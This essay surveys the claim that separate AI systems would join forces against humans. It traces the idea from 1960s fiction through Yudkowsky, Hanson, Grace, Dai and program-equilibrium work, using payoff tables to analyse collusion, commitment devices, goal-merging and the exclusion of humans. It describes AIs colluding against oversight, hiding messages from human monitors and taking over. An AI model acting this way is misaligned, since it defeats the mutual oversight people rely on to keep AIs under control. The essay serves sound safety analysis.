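# The claim that separate AI systems would join forces against humans: how it has been stated and assumed

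## What the claim says and what it must show

The solidarity claim is the view that separate AI systems, with different makers and different goals, would act together against humans. "Solidarity" is only a convenient name, because most people who hold the view do not expect AIs to feel anything for one another. The claim matters because many people hope to keep powerful AIs under control by having some of them watch, test or compete with the others, which would fail if those AIs chose to join the others instead.

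A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several other senses in which researchers use the word. In the sense associated with catastrophe, an AI is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". A system can depart from its makers' intentions without threatening anyone, as a rambling chatbot does. The solidarity claim concerns AIs whose goals give them some reason to want humans out of the way.

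Takeover means AIs gaining control of the world against human wishes, with or without violence. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) says the case for calling this a catastrophe is strongest if humanity loses control over its own future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AIs whose goals do not fit human interests may prefer a world they fully control, and so may disempower the people trying to control them.

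A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, might manage this without allies if it had a long enough lead. The solidarity claim matters most in a multipolar world, where several AIs have similar power and none can dominate the rest. In *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) imagines two ways such a world could arise. Either no company pulls far ahead, or one company builds several AIs to play them off against each other.

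Whether the world will go that way is uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it a hard question in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also count any number of copies working toward the same end as a single AI. By that definition, the claim doesn't cover a thousand copies of one model acting together, only AIs whose goals could conflict.

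### Three versions

People who say that AIs would join forces against humans may mean different things, and evidence for one version of the claim often doesn't support another.

In the loyalty version of the claim, AIs side with other AIs because they care about them as fellow AIs, whether or not they get anything in return. Few serious writers defend this. Ruthenis argues at length that AIs would ally, but explicitly does not attribute the alliance to loyalty. Ruthenis compares the AIs to oligarchs who fear and hate one another and still exploit a population together. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) did find that two of five current models showed more regard for their own model family than for other AIs, but that preference would divide AIs from different makers as readily as it would unite them.

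In the bargain version, AIs with different goals strike a deal because each expects to get more from dividing the world with the others than from serving humans. They need no affection for each other, and each would drop the deal for a better option. Yudkowsky and Soares picture two AIs agreeing on what each of them owns without having to agree that humans own anything. They argue that an AI could rob people and still keep its word to other AIs, just as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without getting a reputation as a thief.

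Such a deal need not involve a conversation. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe collusion as, roughly, secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and note that it can be tacit. In their example, price-setting software began to spread among German petrol stations in 2017, and margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. They see this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted in ways that led them to collude.

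In a correlated failure, many AIs turn on humans simultaneously and for the same reason, without any agreement among them. Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a small number of similar underlying models, which would give them the same weaknesses. Overlapping training data makes the models more alike. A flaw that leads one system to resist shutdown under some unusual condition could then lead thousands to do so at the same time. Financial markets offer a mild precedent, since trading programs with similar strategies can respond to similar signals by all selling at once, without conspiring. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-speed trading programs contributed to the fall, though later studies concluded that they did not cause it.

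A correlated failure and a conspiracy might look the same to humans for the first few hours, but they call for different precautions. Using a greater variety of models should make correlated failure less likely, though it does little against a conspiracy, because AIs of quite different kinds can agree to work together. Rewarding AIs for informing on each other might break up a conspiracy, but it is useless against correlated failure because there is nothing to inform on.

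### A two-AI example

In a simple example, two AIs from different companies must each choose, without seeing the other's choice, either to join the other in a bid against humans or to side with humans and help stop any such bid. If both join, the bid succeeds and each gets 45 points. If both side with humans, people stay in charge and each AI gets 20. If only one joins, the bid fails and that AI gets 0, while the other gets 30 for helping to stop it.

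| | B joins A | B sides with humans |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins B** | A 45, B 45 | A 0, B 30 |
| **A sides with humans** | A 30, B 0 | A 20, B 20 |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured anything of the kind.

If A expects B to join, A gets 45 by joining and 30 by siding with humans, so it joins. If A expects B to side with humans, A gets 0 by joining and 20 by siding with humans, so it sides with humans. B faces the same payoffs. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both AIs join and one where both side with humans. In each, neither AI can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare separately.

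Both AIs would do better if both joined, but joining is the riskier choice. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will join. Joining is worth 45*p* to A, and siding with humans is worth 30*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 10*p*. Joining is better only if 35*p* is more than 20, so *p* has to be above 4/7, or about 57%. An AI that had no idea what the other would do, and so set *p* at one half, would side with humans, because it would expect 25 from that and 22.5 from joining.

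Suppose humans now offer 50 instead of 30 to an AI that helps them stop a lone rebel. If B joins, A gets 50 by siding with humans and 45 by joining. If B sides with humans, A gets 20 by doing the same and 0 by joining. Siding with humans is now each AI's best choice whatever the other does. Each therefore gets 20, although both would have preferred the 45 they would each get if both joined.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of two parties whose separate interests lead them to a result neither likes. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) ranks the outcomes for a player from best to worst: betraying a partner who cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual betrayal, and cooperating alone. If "cooperate" means joining the other AI, the figures 50, 45, 20 and 0 follow that order. Yudkowsky also warns that people shown such a table tend to read sympathy for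 the other player into it, so the essay makes the second player a machine whose only goal is paperclips.

Sympathy between the AIs, if it exists, changes the game, and the loyalty version of the claim would work this way. Suppose the figures are each AI's own takings, and each AI also values the other's takings at a fraction *w* of its own. Betraying a partner still brings 50, since the partner gets nothing. Standing by the partner brings 45 + 45*w*, which is more than 50 once *w* exceeds one-ninth. So fairly slight loyalty would be enough to make a joint rebellion stable again. If *w* exceeded two-thirds, joining would be best whatever the other AI did.

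### What any version must supply

AIs that choose to act together first need a shared gain. In the example, it is the difference between 45 and 20. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* that the real stakes are very high, because once humans have a superintelligence that serves them, misaligned AIs will never get another chance at the resources of the universe. Two AIs with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to share, however large the prize.

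They also need a way to trust each other, and how much trust they need depends on the game. With the reward at 30, A needs only to be fairly confident that B will join, and a believable message might be enough. With the reward at 50, A does better by betraying B even when B is certain to join. The AIs then lack a credible commitment, a promise the other party has reason to believe will be kept. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is either impossible or carries a penalty. A penalty of more than 5 points for betraying a partner would make joining the better choice for A when B joins. A device by which A joins only if B does would also work, because it rules out the outcomes in which only one joins and leaves a choice between 45 and 20. The proposed devices include source-code reading, in which each AI inspects the other's program, and merging,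 in which the two replace their separate goals with one compromise.

Very similar AIs might not need a device. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that some decision theorists accept: if the other player is enough like me, it will probably choose as I do, so I should pick the option that is best when we both pick it. Here, that option is to join forces. This case falls between a bargain and a correlated failure, because the AIs' common design makes their choices match, but each AI still takes the other's choice into account.

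The last requirement, and the easiest to forget, is a reason why humans cannot offer the AIs a better deal than the AIs offer each other. This is required because humans are players in the game too, and they can raise the 30, the 20 or both.

One possible reason is that the AIs would not believe the humans. Suppose an AI thinks there is a chance *q* that humans will deliver the promised 50, and otherwise expects nothing. Betraying its partner is then worth 50*q*, which is less than 45 if *q* is below 90%, so even modest doubt about human promises can cancel the advantage of the larger reward. Humans would also have trouble trusting the AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could supervise the building of a third that both trust, and that humans could not take part because they could not tell an honest design from a deceptive one.

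Ruthenis gives a more down-to-earth explanation through a story. A member of a tribe tries to play two colonizing nations off against each other by offering to guide one of them to resources both want. The offer is sensible, and the tribe member wants little in return. But the two nations, though bitter enemies, deal with each other far more often than either deals with the tribe. They work out what the tribe member is doing, use the offer as leverage in their own disputes, and eventually agree on terms that the tribe could not have matched.

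The story depends on who can talk to whom, which Ruthenis acknowledges is the crux. People who controlled every channel between their AIs would be better off than the tribe. Ruthenis replies that superintelligences could hide messages in ordinary text, using odd phrasings that no human would notice. That may be true, but the argument then depends on an ability that weaker AIs might not have.

An argument from correlated failure does not require a shared gain, trust between the systems or a failed human offer. It must show that a common flaw would appear in many systems before people noticed the first case and corrected the rest. It must also show that the failures would combine into a takeover, because many AIs failing in different ways would be a disaster but not a takeover.

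### Arguing for the claim and assuming it

An author argues for the solidarity claim by giving reasons why these requirements would be met. An author assumes it by having the AIs in a scenario act together without explaining why, or by taking for granted that they would. The conclusion may read the same either way, but readers have something to check only when the author gives reasons.

Jonathan Paulson (2023), in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, complained that accounts of AI risk commonly assumed good coordination among AIs and that the assumption did not seem well justified. Paulson asked why AIs should coordinate better with each other than with humans, and better than humans do among themselves. A commenter, Adele Lopez, answered that better coordination follows if sufficiently intelligent AIs would both see its benefit and be clever enough to overcome the obstacles. It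 does follow, but the second condition is most of what Paulson was asking about. In the game with the larger reward, an AI clever enough to see that 45 is better than 20 can also see that 50 is better than 45, and being clever does not by itself give it a way to make a promise binding.

Yudkowsky and Soares assert the claim on one page and argue for it more fully on another. "If the AIs get smart enough to matter, they likely collude," they write at the head of their page on AIs that oversee each other. They describe there what the AIs would gain and mention that current models can already pass secret messages, but they refer the reader to their page on the rule of law for why the AIs would have no trouble colluding. That second page contains the reasons about trust and human exclusion. The first page alone is close to a bare assertion, so it is fairer to judge the two together.

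Some accounts of takeover may not need the claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, replied to Paulson that the conquistadors colonized various places while fighting each other, and doubted that AIs would need to coordinate very much to take over the world. The two-AI table leaves out this possibility, because an AI in it can move against humans only by joining the other. Paulson agreed that AIs could disempower humans without being especially good at coordinating, and said the question had been about the separate claim that AIs would be especially good at it.

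## 1966–2009: Machine alliances in fiction and the first arguments against them

Machines that join forces against people appeared in fiction well before researchers argued over whether real ones would. In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, the American government gives a computer called Colossus irreversible control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and each computer asks its makers for a direct link to the other. The governments agree, and the computers start with mathematics but are soon exchanging theories that are too advanced and come too fast for people on either side to follow. When the governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the link is back. The governments give in, and Colossus eventually announces that it controls the world.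 In the 1970 film version, it also announces that it has merged with Guardian.

Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) also starts with rival war computers, here American, Soviet and Chinese, but they don't form an alliance. The American computer becomes conscious and absorbs the other two. It hates the people who made it, so it kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Colossus has no such grudge and expects humanity to love it in time.

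### Yudkowsky on rebellion

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length proposal for designing an AI that would stay benevolent however powerful it became, dismissed the idea that a real AI would feel hatred of this kind. Section 4.4 of the book is titled "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity".

Yudkowsky rejects the resentment that the word "rebellion" implies, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. An AI whose design had failed might still do things that people would call hostile, and might even try to exterminate humanity. But Yudkowsky argues that resentment comes from human evolution. Human ancestors lived for millions of years in tribes where politics helped decide who ate and who found the best mates, so they evolved emotions that made them notice exploitation, resent low status, and overthrow and replace the chief when they had the chance.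 An AI would not have inherited those emotions. Yudkowsky guarantees that even an AI that set about killing everyone would not make speeches about humans having had their day.

This follows from a general principle that Yudkowsky states elsewhere in the work, that complicated instincts do not appear in software by accident. An AI would be about as likely to slant its beliefs toward a random tadpole as toward itself. Yudkowsky does not apply this reasoning to the loyalty version of the solidarity claim, but it counts against that version too. Fellow feeling for other AIs would also be a complicated instinct, and an AI that does not automatically favor itself has even less reason to favor its kind.

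It is doubtful how far this applies to current AI. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI whose programmers would design its goals deliberately. Companies now train models on large amounts of human writing, which is full of resentment and group loyalty, and a model might learn to act on these as well as describe them. Cassel and colleagues found that two current models favored their own model family, which suggests that something like favoritism can appear in an AI that did not evolve in tribes.

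Section 4.4 is about what an AI might feel toward humans and doesn't discuss AIs banding together, a prospect that Yudkowsky would assert outright in 2022. It doesn't rule out a bargain between AIs, since an AI could see an advantage in one without resenting humans. Yudkowsky comes close to describing such a bargain in an earlier part of the work, on friendship. He argues that alliance is a sensible policy for any intelligent agent among rough equals, because they have things it wants and can hurt it. This holds both for an AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake and for one whose ultimate goal is to exterminate humanity, and either would work out for itself how reciprocal alliances operate. By contrast, humans evolved a kind of friendship that outlasts its usefulness, which an AI would have only if its makers put it there.

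Yudkowsky concluded that people should not rely on alliances with AIs, because an AI would lose its reason to cooperate once it was strong enough to try wiping people out. Even an AI that stayed an ally might "pension us off" with 1% of the galaxy and keep the rest. Yudkowsky did not extend this argument in 2001 to two AIs that grew powerful together. They would still be each other's equals after surpassing humans, so they would have reason to deal with each other but no longer with people. Such an alliance would also fail as soon as one AI could gain more by betraying its partner than by standing by it, unless the partner could retaliate.

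### Hanson: who would be next?

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about AI in 2008 and 2011, had already argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that an uprising was unlikely even among minds with human emotions. He imagined a world full of uploads, which are software copies of individual human brains. In this world, investors lend uploads the money to copy themselves, and the copies compete with ordinary workers and drive down wages. Hanson then asked what would happen if the uploads refused to repay their loans and seized everything by force.

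Hanson answered by asking why short people don't rise up tonight and kill all the tall ones. Most societies contain many groups that could take over if their members could coordinate, and they rarely try. Short people who did it would have to wonder whether blond people would be killed next, and they also have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore advised letting uploads live and work among ordinary people, and trade and borrow through the same institutions. In a footnote, he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

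In 2009 Hanson returned to the subject after a workshop where most of the two dozen experts had agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought good law mattered more. He compared people living among vastly more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire to, who would care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they respected a newcomer's property. Humans could likewise be safe, he argued, if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves.

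Readers responded by asking about extermination. The next day Hanson, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, argued that the robots would not readily agree to break that law at human expense. Everyone outside a small group could always agree to kill or enslave it, as working people could do to retirees today. But organizing an attack takes resources, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. A successful attack also makes the next one easier to organize, so participants have more reason to fear becoming victims later. A group with ties throughout society is an especially awkward target. Its members would hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other victims. Many people who dealt with them or cared about them would also suffer from their loss.

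A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much work the fear of being next could do. Suppose humans own a share *s* of all wealth, the AIs own the rest, and the AIs would divide the loot in proportion to what each already has. Each AI then gains *s*/(1 − *s*) times its own holdings. Let *c* be its cost of organizing, as a fraction of those holdings, and *r* the added chance that it later loses everything to a similar attack. The attack pays only if

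*s*/(1 − *s*) > *c* + *r*.

If humans own 1% of the wealth, AIs that seize it gain about 1%. Even with no organizing costs, a 2% added risk of being attacked next makes the attack a bad bargain. If humans own half, each AI would double its wealth, and it would have to be almost certain of being next to be deterred.

By this argument, the dangerous period is when humans still own a great deal but can no longer defend it. This helps explain why Hanson requires that robots be well integrated into society and gain power gradually and peacefully, always respecting the law that keeps the peace among humans and among robots. A sudden jump in ability could leave AIs able to take everything while humans still owned nearly all of it.

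### The comparison with retirees

Under those conditions, Hanson saw no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for people now to exterminate retirees. But people have reasons to spare retirees that don't depend on law. Retirees are their parents, and some of Hanson's readers replied that voters care about their sick and weak relatives. Nearly every worker also expects to retire, so attacking retirees would threaten the attackers' own old age. These reasons don't apply to an AI, which has no human parents and will never become a human.

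Hanson later made a proposal that repairs part of the analogy. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, he called for strong enforcement of contracts through which older generations save for retirement and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. Later generations would hesitate to break these contracts for fear that contract law as a whole would break down. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it might then want them to honor old claims, somewhat as a worker wants pensions to be honored. Hanson conceded that the approach was not guaranteed to work in every scenario.

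Retirees can also keep up with events, while humans might not, and the argument relies on a threatened group hearing about the plan early. One of the uploads that Hanson imagined in 1994 thought about 260 times as fast as a person. At that speed, conspirators could fit more than eight months of thinking into one human day, and people would need AI friends to warn them.

Readers also disputed how rare such attacks are. Some pointed to the many genocides of the past two centuries, and one argued that the killers in Rwanda had coordinated easily. In 1994, Hanson had allowed for a good deal of violence, but only between segregated groups. Rwanda is a hard case for that view, because Hutu and Tutsi lived in the same villages and often intermarried. Another reader, who had looked at the statistics, defended Hanson by arguing that although wars and mass killings by governments took a terrible toll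 in the twentieth century, the average person was still far more likely to die of ordinary medical causes. A low average risk is less reassuring about extermination, which would only have to happen once.

Hanson's advice is also far from current practice. In the 1994 essay, Hanson warned against treating uploads as property, "as just software someone owns", which is how companies own today's AI systems. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson again urged people to live intermingled with robots, so that many natural alliances would include members of both groups, and to minimize formal differences in how institutions treated the two. Little of that integration exists now. If it did, AIs and humans would often be on the same side of a dispute, and an AI that proposed an attack on humans would be threatening the partners of other AIs.

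### Grace: who upholds the law?

Another weakness is that even a strong fear of being next may not keep an AI from joining an attack. A successful attack would raise the danger for every AI, including those that stayed out. An AI that expected the others to attack anyway would lose its share of the loot by staying out, without becoming any safer. So the AIs have a common interest in preventing the first attack, but each needs some further reason to help prevent it.

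Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, gave a reason why AIs might not unite against humans while considering whether law could protect humans from far stronger AIs. Grace had doubted that it could, but came to a qualified yes. In Grace's account, law is a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack in any smaller conflict. Breaking it requires a majority, measured by power, to switch sides at the same time. Anyone who tries to recruit that majority risks punishment, and so does anyone who hears of the plot and keeps quiet. An AI asked to join therefore has its own reason to refuse or to report the plot.

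This protection depends on how many AIs hold power. Suppose each AI that a plotter approaches has a 5% chance of informing. If the plotter needs two recruits, the chance that neither informs is about 90%. If it needs 100, the chance that none informs is below 1%. Grace likewise argues that three agents who together matched everyone else's power could organize a takeover more easily than millions could, and that a single agent stronger than all the rest combined would not need to worry about law. But if many strong AIs upheld the law, humans could be safe even without any power themselves.

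The sum holds only if each AI decides independently. If many of them run on a few similar models, as Hammond and colleagues expect, a plotter might need to persuade only a few distinct minds.

Grace also noted that human societies are weak evidence about AIs, because compassion and perhaps conformity help to keep people peaceful, and AIs might lack them. No one conspires against the elderly or the left-handed, but sympathy could explain that as easily as law. The treatment of people whom others would gladly rob, such as criminals and hated minorities, is a better test. Grace had the impression, without extensive research, that these groups often fare terribly but usually much better than they would with no law.

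In a world with many powerful AIs, Grace worried most about an obvious dividing line between them and humans. Each AI could then expect the others on its side to join an attack, without any discussion that might expose the plot. In the two-AI example, this would raise *p*, each AI's estimate of the chance that the other will join, perhaps past the 57% at which joining becomes the better choice. An attack on everyone across the line would also look like a special case, so the attackers would have less reason to fear being next, and *r* would fall. Grace therefore hoped for many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures, with trade and friendship among them and one set of laws for all.

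The line between humans and AIs is already about as obvious as it can be. AIs might still fear being targeted next if they were just as visibly divided among themselves, for instance by maker or country. An AI from a weak company could then see that it belonged to the next minority.

In *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, Grace gave a practical reason for relying on law. People cannot predict in detail what a smarter mind will do, so they will struggle to tell from its behavior whether it shares their values. They can more easily check whether it follows a simple rule. For example, it is hard to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but virtually impossible to judge whether its decisions about them are the best by some agreed set of values. Grace assumed that no single agent would outpower human society for a long time, and agreed that if one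 AI were to control everything almost at once, its values would probably matter most. Even under Grace's assumption, checking rules might not reveal a conspiracy, because AIs planning to abandon the law together could obey it until then.

Hanson and Grace both expect AIs to uphold a law that covers humans because breaking it would endanger the AIs' own agreements. The argument is much weaker if AIs can make binding promises to each other without that law, because none of them would then need to worry about being the next target.

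## 2008–2019: How AIs might trust each other but not humans

In July 2008 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described a way for AIs to make binding agreements without any law. Dai's message to an internet mailing list, *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), starts with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on the permanent cost of keeping managers and staff from serving themselves instead of the owners.

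Dai thought two AIs could merge without permanent monitoring. They would build a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of their own, check it only while they were building it, and hand over everything they owned and knew. If this worked, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until a single agent controlled everything.

The message excludes humans only by implication, since it doesn't mention them. Dai supposed that minds that cannot merge could instead rewrite themselves to share a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had done it, but humans can't rewrite themselves this way either.

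In December 2008, Yudkowsky made what may be the earliest clear statement that AIs would cooperate with each other and exclude humans. He made it during a long online debate with Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, a process the two called "foom". Hanson expected a whole economy of machines to improve together, and in a post on December 9 he discussed why Yudkowsky feared even that. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that such AIs would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". This was a side remark, since he worried most about a single AI that would not need allies.

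Yudkowsky's reason was about trust. Hanson had written that purely selfish creatures could run a global economy perfectly well, with somewhat more policing. Yudkowsky replied that selfish humans would do badly because their attention is limited, whereas an AI could watch all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers. Hanson's own post had suggested that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to show that they would keep a commitment or that they believed what they said. But Hanson warned that self-deception might just move into the process that produced the beliefs, so inspectors might also need a record of where the beliefs came from.

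Hanson replied to the comment but did not address the point about humans. In another post the same day, he gave an early version of his argument about law, predicting that even unproductive survivors from earlier times could live well on a tiny share of the future's vast wealth. He doubted that anyone would enforce a system that gave those survivors most of the income. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would get rid of such a system, and what exactly they would be thinking. The question was fair, but he also needed to answer it for his own prediction.

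When the two debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, someone in the audience asked whether a computer with social skills might go to the other computers and propose a revolution. The idea got a laugh. Hanson answered that software is mostly compliant, and that he would not want to buy a program that acted like a wild chimpanzee, doing its tasks for a few hours and then one day smashing everything. His answer gives good reason to expect buyers to reject programs that visibly misbehave, but less reason to expect them to reject one that behaves well until it has found allies.

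### Reading the other side's program

Trust is hardest to establish in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, because a player who cheats has no future dealings to lose. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* describes such a case. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humans can't produce without working with a machine from another dimension, which wants the substance to make paperclips. They have never dealt with each other before and never will again. At the end, each side gets one chance to grab more than its share, but grabbing destroys some of the substance.

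If neither grabs, humans save two billion people and the machine gets two paperclips. If only the humans grab, they save three billion and the machine gets nothing. If only the machine grabs, it gets three paperclips and the humans save nobody. If both grab, humans save one billion and the machine gets one paperclip. As in any prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by grabbing, whatever the other does, but if both grab, a billion people die who would have lived if neither had.

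Standard game theory predicts this result because neither side's choice can influence the other's. But if the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing, what one does can depend on what the other would do.

McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, according to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014). Such a program can't be exploited, but it refuses to cooperate with almost every other program. Even Howard's and McAfee's programs would fail to recognize each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee used the language of mathematical logic. LaVictoire and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". AIs from rival companies would not be exact copies of each other,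 so this method doesn't support the claim that separate AIs would join forces against humans.

A program could instead run a copy of its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

LaVictoire and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, avoid this problem with a program they call FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. No other program can cheat FairBot either, provided that the mathematics FairBot uses proves only true statements.

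The paper shows that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, which Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This isn't obvious, since each might instead fail to find a proof and defect. The argument relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a system of mathematics can prove the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can also prove S itself. A system of this kind therefore can't generally prove that whatever it can prove is true. It can do so only for those sentences that it can also prove outright.

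Take two FairBots, F and G, written by different people in different programming languages. "Provable" here means provable in ordinary arithmetic.

1. F cooperates if it is provable that G cooperates, and G cooperates if it is provable that F does. Anyone can read this off the two programs.
2. So if both of those things are provable, both programs cooperate.
3. A proof that both cooperate also proves it of each one separately.
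4. It follows that if "both cooperate" is provable, then both cooperate.
5. This is exactly the kind of sentence that Löb's theorem requires, so "both cooperate" is provable.
6. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Let A stand for "F cooperates", B for "G cooperates" and □ for "it is provable that". The programs give □B → A and □A → B. Together these imply □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and A ∧ B then follows by Löb's theorem.

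Neither program has to run the other, so there is no endless loop. They don't have to use the same system of logic, as long as each can reproduce the proofs of some common system strong enough for the argument. A real program can't search forever, but one that checks every proof up to a certain length will also work if the limit is high enough. Such a search would often be far too slow to be practical.

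In the two-AI example, when betraying a partner earned 50 points, ordinary players ended up with 20 each. Two FairBots that counted joining forces as cooperation would get 45 each. They wouldn't need to like each other, expect to meet again or have a court to appeal to.

LaVictoire and colleagues think FairBot is too generous, because it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody. Their improved version, PrudentBot, requires a second proof, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but defects against any program that cooperates unconditionally. They defend this with the example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and put the person in the hospital, with a small chance of starting an outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus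 by infecting friends. The example is a joke, but if AIs reasoned like PrudentBot, being harmless and trusting would not protect humans.

### Merging two goals into one

Dai's merger requires the AIs to agree on what their successor should want. Suppose one AI wants as many telescopes as possible and another wants as much coral as possible. There are 60 mountain sites and 60 coastal sites, and the AIs value them differently.

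| | Points to the telescope AI | Points to the coral AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Each mountain site** | 3 | 1 |
| **Each coastal site** | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a fight between the two would wreck a third of the sites and leave each side with half of the rest. Each would then hold 20 mountain sites and 20 coastal ones, worth 80 points.

Now suppose they build a successor that gives their goals equal weight. The successor values a mountain site at 1.5 points with a telescope (half of 3) and 0.5 with coral (half of 1). It therefore puts telescopes on all the mountains and, by the same reasoning, coral on all the coasts. Each goal gets 180 points, more than twice what fighting would bring.

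Any weight for telescopes between one-quarter and three-quarters gives the same result. But at a weight of 0.8, a coastal site counts for 0.8 if used for a telescope and 0.6 if used for coral, so the successor would build telescopes everywhere, and the coral AI would rather fight.

A weighted average can also be a poor way to share things. If every site were worth the same to both AIs, whichever AI had more than half the weight would get everything. They would have to agree on the division itself, or on a lottery. Merging makes an agreement binding, but the AIs still have to reach one, and they could disagree about which division to choose among those that give both of them more than 80.

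They also have to hand over their property, and neither will want to go first. One solution is to program the successor to serve only the telescope AI if the coral AI fails to hand over its share, and vice versa, so that going first is safe. Hidden property would be harder to rule out, such as a secret copy of one of the AIs on a rented computer.

Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argued that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws as humans. This counted against Hanson's hope that AIs would protect human property under the same law that kept the peace among them. If AIs are likely to be able to merge, Dai argued, trying to make human institutions last into the AI era is probably futile.

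Guive Assadi's more recent *The case for AI property rights* supports the opposite conclusion. Assadi makes the same point as Hanson about the fear of being next, and adds that even an AI that kept its own property would find little to buy, because others would stop working and investing. Both arguments assume that the AIs remain separate owners. Once the telescope AI and the coral AI have merged, neither can rob the other. AIs might start out as the separate owners Assadi describes and later stop being separate by getting much better at making agreements. Filan's interview with Assadi, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), covers both the fear of being next and the possibility of such step changes.

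Dai also drew a conclusion about corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change how they work. It seemed to Dai that such an AI could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or not in the same way. In the example, suppose the telescope AI's owners insist on being able to switch off the successor, and coral gets nothing if they do. The coral AI would be trading a certain 80 points for 180 points that the owners could take away. It would refuse if it thought the chance of a shutdown was more than about 56%.

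Dai saw this as a problem for AI safety, since an AI that can't join such deals may lose out to those that can. But the same limitation helps if the worry is that AIs will conspire against humans, because such an AI would make a poor partner. The disadvantage also matters less as long as humans decide which AIs get computers, money and work.

### How humans drop out of the deal

Humans have trouble making such a bargain because they can't check an AI's program or show it one of their own. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate, so it would defect against any human, however honest.

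The more serious of these two difficulties is that an AI that meant to keep its word to humans might have no way to prove it. Humans would then have to trust honest and dishonest AIs alike, or trust neither. The other difficulty is less serious because a superintelligence might predict people quite well from their past behavior, without reading their brains. People can also make their promises believable, for example by signing contracts or leaving deposits.

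AIs might widen the gap by redesigning themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concede that this sounds like a lot of trouble, but they think it would be worthwhile because parties that can guarantee they won't cheat can make many more deals. They say humans would still be left out because humans could not spot a fraudulent design.

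That is easier to believe of a superintelligence than of an AI only somewhat more capable than the people checking it. People who had one AI they could trust might also have it check the others. They would first have to establish that they could trust it, but that would be less work than checking every AI themselves.

Humans also start with much better access to an AI than other AIs have. The company that trains it has its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, and can run it thousands of times in invented situations and compare the results. A rival company's AI normally can't see the weights or run these tests. For AIs to trust each other more than humans can trust them, they would need to get hold of each other's weights and be much better than humans at reading them.

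Even if humans could verify everything, they would still need something to bargain with. If they couldn't wreck any sites, the AIs would have no reason to leave them anything. But suppose humans could wreck 10 of the mountain sites and 10 of the coastal ones by resisting. Each AI's goal would then get 150 points instead of 180, so both AIs would do better to leave humans up to nine sites of each kind in return for peace.

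Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with an imaginary city where the law gives mice most of the property and has them make all the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. Nobody can predict how that arrangement would end, but the humans would surely gain nearly all the real power. The mice would lose because they couldn't enforce the law, and reading human minds would hardly help them.

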